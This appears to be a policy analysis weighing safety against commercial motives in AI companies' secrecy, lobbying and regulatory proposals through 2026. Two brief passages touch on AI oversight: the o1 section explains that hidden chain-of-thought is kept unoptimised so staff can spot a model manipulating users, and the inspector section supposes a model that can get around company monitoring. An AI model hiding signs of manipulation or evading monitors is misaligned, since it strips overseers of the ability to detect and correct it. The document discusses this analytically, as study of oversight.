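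OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to "freely collaborate" with others. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, about interviews in which Musk and Altman had praised open-source AI. Hassabis called the approach "actually very dangerous" and pointed him to a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. The same day Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the post's argument to Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces their exchange from the court record.

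The argument is that if an AI might suddenly become enormously capable, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then OpenAI publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that everyone should share in the benefits, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

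In the email, Sutskever gave safety as the reason for future secrecy and a business advantage as a reason for openness. OpenAI had nothing to sell in January 2016, so the email is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent its safety reason later to protect a product.

The email reflects less well on OpenAI's candour. After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted it in a blog post to show that he had always accepted some secrecy, but ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quoted those words and concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. Sutskever didn't go that far, but he clearly expected OpenAI to give up a policy that was helping it hire.

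An earlier email shows why the two motives are hard to separate. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Anyone who believes this can see beating a rival, and keeping secrets from it, as a way to make the world safer.

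### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, but released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions one at a time over the next nine months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the pauses left time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI warned that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a partner's findings, could still change its plan to release the largest one.

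It released that version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI published several findings with it:

- People gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.
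- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI withheld the weights while it studied the danger, published what it found, and then released the weights. A company trying to keep out competitors would not have released them. But OpenAI also got a lot of publicity. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of its own model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the fanfare was useful because the field would need historical examples of how to handle risky research, and somebody had to create the first ones.

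The original caution looked excessive after no disaster followed the full release, but OpenAI could not have known in February that none would. It admitted in November that determined people could build such a model themselves. Its next model, GPT-3, stayed closed, and in 2020 OpenAI began selling access to it. From then on, keeping weights secret also brought in money, so it is harder to tell from the later documents whether the motive was safety or competition.

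### Sutskever's ranking of the reasons

In the GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI attributed its omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, without ranking the two. It also promised to share further technical details with more outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Sutskever said in two interviews that competition was a bigger reason than safety for OpenAI's secrecy. He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", although he expected that to change as models became more powerful (Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, that OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive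 environment", and that limiting information for safety reasons would become important in the future.

This is the best evidence in the record that the motive was commercial. OpenAI's chief scientist put competition first both times, even though safety was the more respectable answer. Two months later, Altman told the Senate how dangerous the technology might become.

The most widely repeated line from the Verge interview gave a different impression. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to openness, Sutskever said "Flat out, we were wrong", because it made no sense to open-source an extremely potent AI. Fortune (2023) quoted this as a comment on the dangers of AI. Sutskever was talking about future systems, so this answer is compatible with his less famous one, but only the less famous one explains why OpenAI hid the details of GPT-4.

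Vincent also asked whether OpenAI was hiding its training data to avoid copyright lawsuits. Sutskever said that training data "is technology" and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether the data was free of pirated material.

### Anthropic's pitch and OpenAI's hidden reasoning

In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a document that Anthropic had prepared for investors. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reported that Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion of it on a model ten times as capable as any then available. Anthropic predicted in the document that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone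 to catch up in subsequent cycles".

VentureBeat connected the pitch with fears of "industrial capture", in which a handful of companies would control the resources needed for AI. In the quoted passages, Anthropic told investors that it could gain a permanent lead by training the best models, but did not mention secrecy or regulation. Start-ups also tend to promise investors a lasting advantage over competitors, so the pitch is better evidence of what Anthropic thought would raise money than of why it kept its weights private. The pitch does confirm that Anthropic saw the commercial rewards that Howard feared would go to a few companies.

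When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it gave reasons for another kind of secrecy, which was hiding the model's chain of thought, the written working it produces before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that OpenAI staff might one day read this working for signs that a model was manipulating a user. For that to work, OpenAI could not train the model to keep its working polite or within the rules, because the model might learn to leave out the signs staff were looking for. But OpenAI did not want users to see uncensored working either. It decided to show them a summary, after weighing "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

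The safety argument is serious and explains why an ordinary user should see only a summary, but not why OpenAI could not show the full text to a safety researcher who agreed not to publish it. The competitive argument explains withholding it from everyone. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies training their models on o1's reasoning, a form of distillation. As a developer who builds on such models, he was unhappy with the decision.

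OpenAI's attitude to publishing weights also changed with the market. In January 2025 the free app of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's store. Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They’ve ‘Been on the Wrong Side’* reported that about a week later Altman conceded OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about openness. That August the company released two open-weight models. DeepSeek's success had made keeping weights private a greater commercial disadvantage, though publishing them was no safer than it had been a week before Altman's remark.

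### What the Musk lawsuit disclosed

Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) draws on thousands of pages of evidence that the court unsealed before the trial, including text messages from 2022 about Stability AI and its free image model. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough to hurt Stability. Mira Murati, a senior colleague, thought getting OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible would help the company keep its lead and reduce competition.

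OpenAI's leaders were therefore considering using openness against a rival while they kept their own best language models closed. The messages show that commercial motives affected decisions about what to release. They also complicate the charge, because its supporters usually treat openness as a threat to incumbents, not as a tactic an incumbent might use.

At the trial in spring 2026, Musk testified that Altman had assured him OpenAI would be "open-sourced and a charity", according to Courthouse News. Musk's lawyer said OpenAI had failed to open-source its technology or put safety first (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

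OpenAI's lawyers answered that in 2022 the company had publicly removed the "open source" mission from its certification to avoid speeding up competitors, according to the courtroom summary in KTVU's *Live updates*. The motive could have been commercial, or it could have been fear of a reckless race to build AI, and the summary does not make clear which OpenAI meant.

Much of the other evidence concerned money and control. Musk's side cited the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who wrote that he might gain as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit company. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from the journal. Zico Kolter, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that in his experience the company did not put profit before safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. His inside knowledge makes this testimony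 useful, but as a board member he is partly defending his own work.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central question as whether either Altman or Musk could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the merits and left that question unanswered (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. PBS reported that Musk promised to appeal.

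### Sorting the secrets by what they protect

The documents show that both safety and competition motivated the secrecy. What the companies withheld is a better guide to how much each motive mattered. A company that keeps secrets for safety would withhold whatever could help someone do harm and publish whatever lets outsiders check the danger. A company that keeps them for competition would withhold whatever could help a rival, even if publishing it would be harmless.

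| Item | If safety is the reason | If competition is the reason | What OpenAI did with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withhold if the model is dangerous | Withhold if customers would pay for access | Withheld |
| Training data | Describe it, leaving out hazardous material | Withhold | Withheld |
| Computing power | Publish | Withhold | Withheld |
| Energy use | Publish | Withhold, since it hints at computing power | Withheld |
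| Results of safety tests | Publish, leaving out instructions for misuse | Publish the flattering ones | Published a long account of risks |

OpenAI would have kept the weights private for either reason, so their secrecy isn't evidence of its motive. The middle rows are more useful, because a figure for computing power doesn't help anyone misuse a model. Outsiders need that figure to judge how powerful a model might be, and Biden's executive order based its reporting threshold on computing power. A description of the training data would also help them. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told The Verge that without one, people could not tell where GPT-4 would fail. He compared it to a self-driving car that might never have been trained in snow.

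Disclosing energy use would help a rival a little, since anyone who knows roughly how efficient the chips are can estimate computing power from electricity use. A company may also hide its energy use to avoid criticism over its carbon footprint, just as it may hide its training data for fear of copyright lawsuits. These last two motives have nothing to do with preventing catastrophe and are not quite competitive either.

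The last row counts in OpenAI's favour. Few companies would advertise a product with a long account of how people might misuse it. The account may have helped promote the model by making it sound powerful, but it also gave critics and regulators material to use against the company.

Defenders of the companies can reasonably object to this test, because fear of a race to build dangerous models is also a reason to hide methods from rivals. Still, a company motivated by that fear rather than by competition would have no reason to hide the figures from a trustworthy inspector. It could also publish the details of an old model once free models had overtaken it, since those details would no longer speed anyone up.

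### Three years of transparency scores

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, mainly at Stanford University, provides a better sample than GPT-4 alone. It scored each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about its best-known model, such as whether the developer disclosed the sources of its data, with one point for each yes. The questions covered the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. In 2023 the researchers searched public information and let the companies dispute the results. In 2024 the companies submitted their own reports, often with information they had not published before.

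| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all developers scored | 37 | 58 | 40 |

The fall in 2025 is partly due to changes in measurement. The researchers replaced many of the questions with harder ones, and the set of developers changed, with 10 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Comparing companies within a year is therefore more reliable than comparing one company across years.

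The subjects that companies kept secret fit a competitive motive better than a safety motive. In 2023 the ten developers averaged about 20% of the available points for data and 17% for computing power. They averaged 62% for describing what their models could do, but only 24% for describing the risks. A company that kept secrets only to protect the public would have scored much higher on risks. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that companies were still most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people used the models after release.

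But the companies that warned about extinction were not unusually secretive. In 2025 Meta scored lower than all three, and Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, scored 18. A company cannot plausibly say it is too dangerous to describe the training data of a model that anyone can download. Meta and Mistral evidently had other reasons, probably concerns about competition and copyright, and those reasons applied to OpenAI and Anthropic too.

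Companies that did not cite safety also kept their data and computing power secret. This supports the charge in part, because it suggests that OpenAI would have hidden these details even if nobody there had worried about safety, so the safety explanation for them looks like an addition. It also weakens the charge, because it suggests that the explanation gained OpenAI little. Safety-justified secrecy mattered most for weights, where it gave the companies an argument that also applied to their competitors.

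IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM was not competing to build the most capable model, so it had less to lose by helping companies that were.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a company withholding a model on safety grounds. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic would have kept the weights private in any case, but it also withheld from the public the service it normally sells, which makes the case a better test of motive than most.

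Sceptics offered two other explanations. One was marketing, as Whittaker had said of the extinction warnings. The other was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone and described the shortage as a precaution.

Evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually capable weakens the marketing explanation. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. Exploiting flaws is the more dangerous ability, because an attacker who finds one still has to write code that uses it to break in. Anthropic's warning was therefore sound about exploiting flaws and less certain about finding them. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws, but that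 total doesn't show how many an older model would have found.

A shortage of chips is harder to rule out, because outsiders don't know Anthropic's capacity. A company that was only short of chips could have raised the price or kept a waiting list, so choosing customers who needed to repair their software makes more sense as a precaution. But if Anthropic could not have served everyone anyway, the restriction cost it less than it seemed to, and is weaker evidence of how much money the company would give up for safety.

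On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A company worried about hacking would release the model once it could block that use, which is what Anthropic did. But a company that wanted publicity would also have released it eventually, to gain customers. Neither marketing nor a chip shortage explains the safeguards well, because a filter that turns away requests annoys some paying customers and does not make a model cheaper to run.

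On balance, the case supports the view that Anthropic meant what it said about the danger. It is weak evidence about what the company would do if it had more to lose by waiting, because the wait lasted only about two months. Epoch AI also had to work from public evidence, mostly about a model that few outsiders could use, so anyone who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating had no good way to check.

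### Inspectors who can see the secrets

Banks have long kept customers' accounts closed to the public but open to government examiners, who report on whether the bank is sound. The same method could separate the two motives for secrecy in AI, because an inspector can learn a training method or a worrying test result without passing it to a competitor. When GPT-4 came out, Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at a British think tank, told The Verge that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but that individual companies shouldn't be making such decisions and that independent third parties should examine the risks.

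Until recently, employees were best placed to check a company's reasons for secrecy, and in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter some current and former employees asked for the freedom to speak publicly. Arrangements announced in late 2026 gave outsiders a closer look. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* described an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covered METR and three other organisations.

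| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within an agreed scope |
| Who decides on publication | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | The assessors, though OpenAI can ask for delays |
| What the company can remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

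These terms largely meet the promise OpenAI made three and a half years earlier, in the GPT-4 report, to show outsiders more technical details.

Commercial secrecy could return through the right to redact. Suppose an inspector finds that a model can get around the company's monitoring, but explaining how would reveal the monitoring system's design. The company has a good reason to remove the explanation, which would help both rivals and attackers, but not the finding itself. A rule that let the inspector say how much the company had removed, and whether the cuts changed the conclusion, would protect the design without hiding the danger.

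Delaying a report can do as much damage as redacting it. Developers now release new models every few months, and a report that arrives after a launch cannot influence the decision to launch. OpenAI can only request a delay, and how often the assessors agree will matter more than how its right to ask is worded.

METR's access at Anthropic is also an exception, because the company gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Six people from one nonprofit are therefore the outsiders best able to judge whether keeping the company's secrets protects the public.

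## What the companies lobbied for

The companies' requests to lawmakers are easier to check than their reasons for secrecy, because bills and many of the letters about them are public. The accusers most often cite Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023. He asked for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke the safety rules. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits.

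Altman proposed an exemption too. He told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source developers working at a smaller scale, and he wrote on X that week that regulatory capture was bad. He thought a limit on computing power would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, and that a limit based on a model's abilities, such as helping someone create a new pathogen, would be better but harder to apply. Almost every start-up of 2023 would have fallen below either limit. But a start-up trying to catch OpenAI would have needed a licence just as it became a serious competitor, so the exemption only partly answers the charge.

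Some big companies disagreed with Altman. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for rules on particular uses of AI instead of a new agency, a position close to what LeCun and Ng wanted.

That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that Howard was answering, worked the idea out in more detail. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote it with academics and policy researchers. They proposed enforceable safety standards and a requirement that developers register with the government and report to it. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. *Frontier AI Regulation* called self-regulation an important first step but said governments would have to intervene.

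Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in a plan they published that September, but Congress passed no such law. OpenAI's request for a licence is therefore good evidence of what the company was willing to ask for in public, but not of how hard it would have worked to get it.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

A month after the hearing, Time published documents showing what OpenAI had asked for in Europe. In September 2022 the company had sent officials a white paper about the draft AI Act. The Act puts heavy duties, such as keeping records and ensuring human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. Officials were considering whether general-purpose models belonged in that class, since customers might use them in risky ways. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself.

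The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, and it gave their makers a shorter list of duties. Time found that the text included several changes OpenAI had proposed. That doesn't prove OpenAI caused those changes, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied along similar lines. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views.

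The white paper is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks. OpenAI sent it eight months before the hearing, and it concerned existing models, whereas Altman wanted licences for more powerful ones. Stronger evidence came about a week after the hearing, when he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he took this back within days. His positions were consistent, but only because the strict rules he favoured applied to models that nobody had built yet.

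OpenAI was one of many lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry. Their interviewees described attempts to weaken the Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. A company trying to shut out open-source competitors would have opposed the wider exemption.

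### Where each company stood, law by law

The table lists the main fights since then. A dash means that there is no well-documented position.

| Law | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz | Independent safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sought lighter duties, later signed the voluntary code | Signed the code | Sought lighter duties, later signed the code | Refused to sign the code | – | Wanted general-purpose models covered |
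| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Against | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Against | Against | Against | For |
| California SB 53 (2025, law) | Did not back it | For | Did not back it | Did not back it | Critical | For |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, law) | Welcomed the final version | Criticised an early version, then supported it | – | – | Against | For |
| Federal block on state AI laws (2025, failed in Congress) | For | Against | For | For | For | Against |
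| Massachusetts Senate bill (2026, pending) | Against | For | Against | – | – | – |

SB 1047 comes closest to a test of what OpenAI wanted. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it spared nearly all start-ups. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should be federal. But no federal rules were on offer in 2024, so in practice OpenAI chose no rule over one that mainly covered companies like itself, which is the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts.

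The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with laws on the most powerful models as of October 2026: California, New York and Illinois. These laws deal with transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass all three, but he doesn't mention the company's hesitation over New York's RAISE Act. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, his co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, although it was designed to cover only the largest developers.

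The companies disagreed most sharply about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without replacing the state rules with a federal one. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called this the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) reported that OpenAI and Google had also argued for blocking state rules. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in May that Anthropic had lobbied members of Congress to vote against the bill containing the ban.

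Two senators proposed a compromise that would shorten the block from ten years to five. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, and the Consumer Federation of America both rejected it. The Federation said the compromise would help companies "evade accountability" (Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the block.

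Supporters tried again in December, through the annual defence bill, and failed again. Insurance Journal (2025) called this a letdown for Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture two months earlier, led this attempt to pass a measure that most of Anthropic's large competitors wanted.

Wanting a national standard can be reasonable, since fifty different laws would be a nuisance for everyone, especially small companies. Pre-emption can be a request for better rules or for no rules, depending on what would replace the state laws, and the first 2025 attempt included no replacement.

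In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate went further than any state so far, with a bill that would make the leading developers undergo an independent review of each model's catastrophic risks at least every 120 days and publish the findings. The state could not use the findings to stop development. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that reviewers would look for risks of disasters that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

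Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill the strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI said the bill's reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks, and preferred Illinois's yearly audit, which mostly checks whether a company has followed its own safety rules. OpenAI's lobbyist Donnie Fowler compared that audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart. Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the bill, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

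The state's House of Representatives had passed a rival version without any of these provisions. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators were still trying to reconcile the two versions in early December, and that the bill would die unless they finished by 5 January.

OpenAI has a fair point about delay. But by then Altman was publicly calling for outside testing of the most powerful models while his company opposed the American bill that came closest to requiring it.

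### Money for candidates

Much of the political money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give to candidates directly. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. An expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. These are the first large sums that each side announced:

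| Who gave | To whom | Amount | What the group wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others | Leading the Future | More than $100 million pledged (August 2025) | Light national rules in place of state laws |
| Meta | American Technology Excellence Project | Tens of millions pledged (September 2025) | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million (February 2026) | Candidates who support AI safeguards |

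Pledged money may not be spent, and the table does not give totals for the 2026 elections. Brockman also gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Even so, the early money against regulation was several times what Anthropic gave on the other side. Leading the Future sent other legislators a clear warning by choosing as its first target Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

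Anthropic's donation also deserves suspicion, because it supports candidates who would regulate an industry Anthropic competes in. In June 2026 Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals on testing and job losses.

### Two studies of industry influence

A list of positions covers only what companies did publicly. To learn about the rest, Wei and colleagues interviewed people who watch the process, in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes in early 2024. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, and a few were European. Wei asked each what regulation should achieve, who in the industry was trying to influence it, and what those companies wanted, then showed them a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

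Most participants feared weak rules or none. In 15 sessions, they mentioned agenda-setting, or steering what officials regard as the problem, for example by arguing that regulation would let China win. They mentioned ordinary lobbying in 13 sessions and influence over academic research in 10.

Interviewees in nine sessions raised what Wei and colleagues call information management, mainly withholding facts that officials need. One cited the lack of technical details about GPT-4. Officials who know little about a model have to rely on its maker when they write the rules, and so may write weak ones. This political use of secrecy is quite different from the one LeCun described.

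Only three interviewees discussed using policy to hurt competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said companies had not yet made AI into a successful business, so they were not trying to use regulation to keep competitors out. The other thought legal barriers to entry were irrelevant in an industry of "billion-dollar training runs".

A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays almost nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 partly fits this description, because Anthropic had published a safety policy well before California required one. But OpenAI and Google had published theirs too, and they did not back the bill.

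Most of the interviewees doubted that US policy was already captured, but that finding is nearly three years old. When Wei interviewed them, no American law on such models was in force, so there was little to capture, and SB 1047 had only just begun moving through California's legislature. One of the reasons for doubting the moat theory also no longer holds. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI.

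The study records what experts feared and believed, not what lobbyists said in private. Wei and colleagues counted what people brought up, so the small number who raised competition doesn't mean that participants in the other 14 sessions rejected the idea.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues studied news reports. They listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation, sorted into five categories. They tried the list out on 25 articles and then applied it to 75 from Reuters, reading and labelling each by hand. They found 249 instances in the 100 articles.

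The two most common categories were influence over how people talk about AI and evasion of the law, which includes contested readings of copyright, privacy, labour and antitrust law. Birhane and colleagues also noted how people justified these practices. The three most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest was at stake. Warnings of catastrophe were not among them, which counts against the view that fear of extinction is the industry's main lobbying tool.

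The study has major limitations, some of which Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. They counted what journalists reported and did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Three-quarters of the articles came from one news agency. Their definition of capture is also much broader than Wei's. It includes training a model on books without permission, which may break the law but does not necessarily change any policy. Their "Big AI" category ranges from Apple and Nvidia to Anthropic and DeepSeek, so the total of 249 does not distinguish between companies that lobby for different things. They published the study in June 2026, before that autumn's proposals.

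Public comments appear less open to industry control than either study might suggest. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI policy requests. Holding length constant, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Businesses would be expected to cite more evidence if they were overwhelming officials with technical material. The paper found little support for the view that comments alone let industry control what officials know, though private meetings and dinners leave no comparable record.

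### The testing proposals of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, the heads of the three companies LeCun had accused each published a plan for regulation, all within a five-week period. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compared each plan with an existing body.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The FAA, which regulates American aviation | FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves | The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog |
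| Who would run it | The US government | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
| How it would get its way | Power to block a release from the start | Voluntary reviews that could become a condition of sale | Access to the best models and to markets |

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, gives the most detail. It would require a qualified third party to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and the use of AI to speed up AI research in ways that worsen the other three. The government could stop or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four risks and to protect companies against political favouritism.

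Two years earlier he had warned against legislating "too prescriptively, too early". He says that in 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability persuaded him that the risks had arrived. This account is reasonable and shows that his earlier objection was not simply a way to postpone laws forever. But he justifies the new position mainly by how dangerous the models have become, and says much less about whether the science of testing, which he called weak in 2024, has improved.

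These plans look more like Stigler's barriers to entry than anything the companies had proposed since 2023. A developer would need approval before selling its best model. Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would pay for the body that gives approval. Under Altman's, the incumbents' models would be part of the reward for complying.

The companies may also have wanted predictable rules. By July the Trump administration had already intervened twice to restrict or delay models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, so a lack of formal rules no longer meant freedom from government intervention. An executive who expects officials to step in anyway may prefer published rules to case-by-case decisions, and one of Wei's interviewees had listed "regulatory certainty" among the things companies want. Smaller developers would benefit from certainty too, if they could afford the tests.

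### Agreeing to slow down

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that AI was improving faster than anyone could make it safe, partly because AI was now helping to build its successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Within a day, Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

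The agreement among companies to hold back better products could well violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Amodei therefore wanted a waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, pointed out that the companies had nobody to ask for one in Europe.

The idea of an antitrust exemption predated the essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The amendment alone does not show who asked for it. But by October, companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

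The response was hostile. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). On the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". Four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), their evidence consists of the companies' own public statements.

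The complaint about a cartel differs from the one LeCun made in 2023, because a cartel stops existing companies from competing with each other, while a licence keeps newcomers out. A joint slowdown would be convenient for the leading company, which could spend less on the race without losing its place. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf thinks Amodei's concern may well be genuine but notes that Amodei is asking everyone to slow down while his own company is winning.

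On its own, though, a slowdown would work poorly as a cartel, because companies outside it, including Meta and the Chinese developers, would keep improving and soon take customers from the members. The members could profit for long only if a law also held back the outsiders. Government supervision offers little reassurance, since Stigler's airline regulator limited competition among the existing airlines and also refused to admit new ones.

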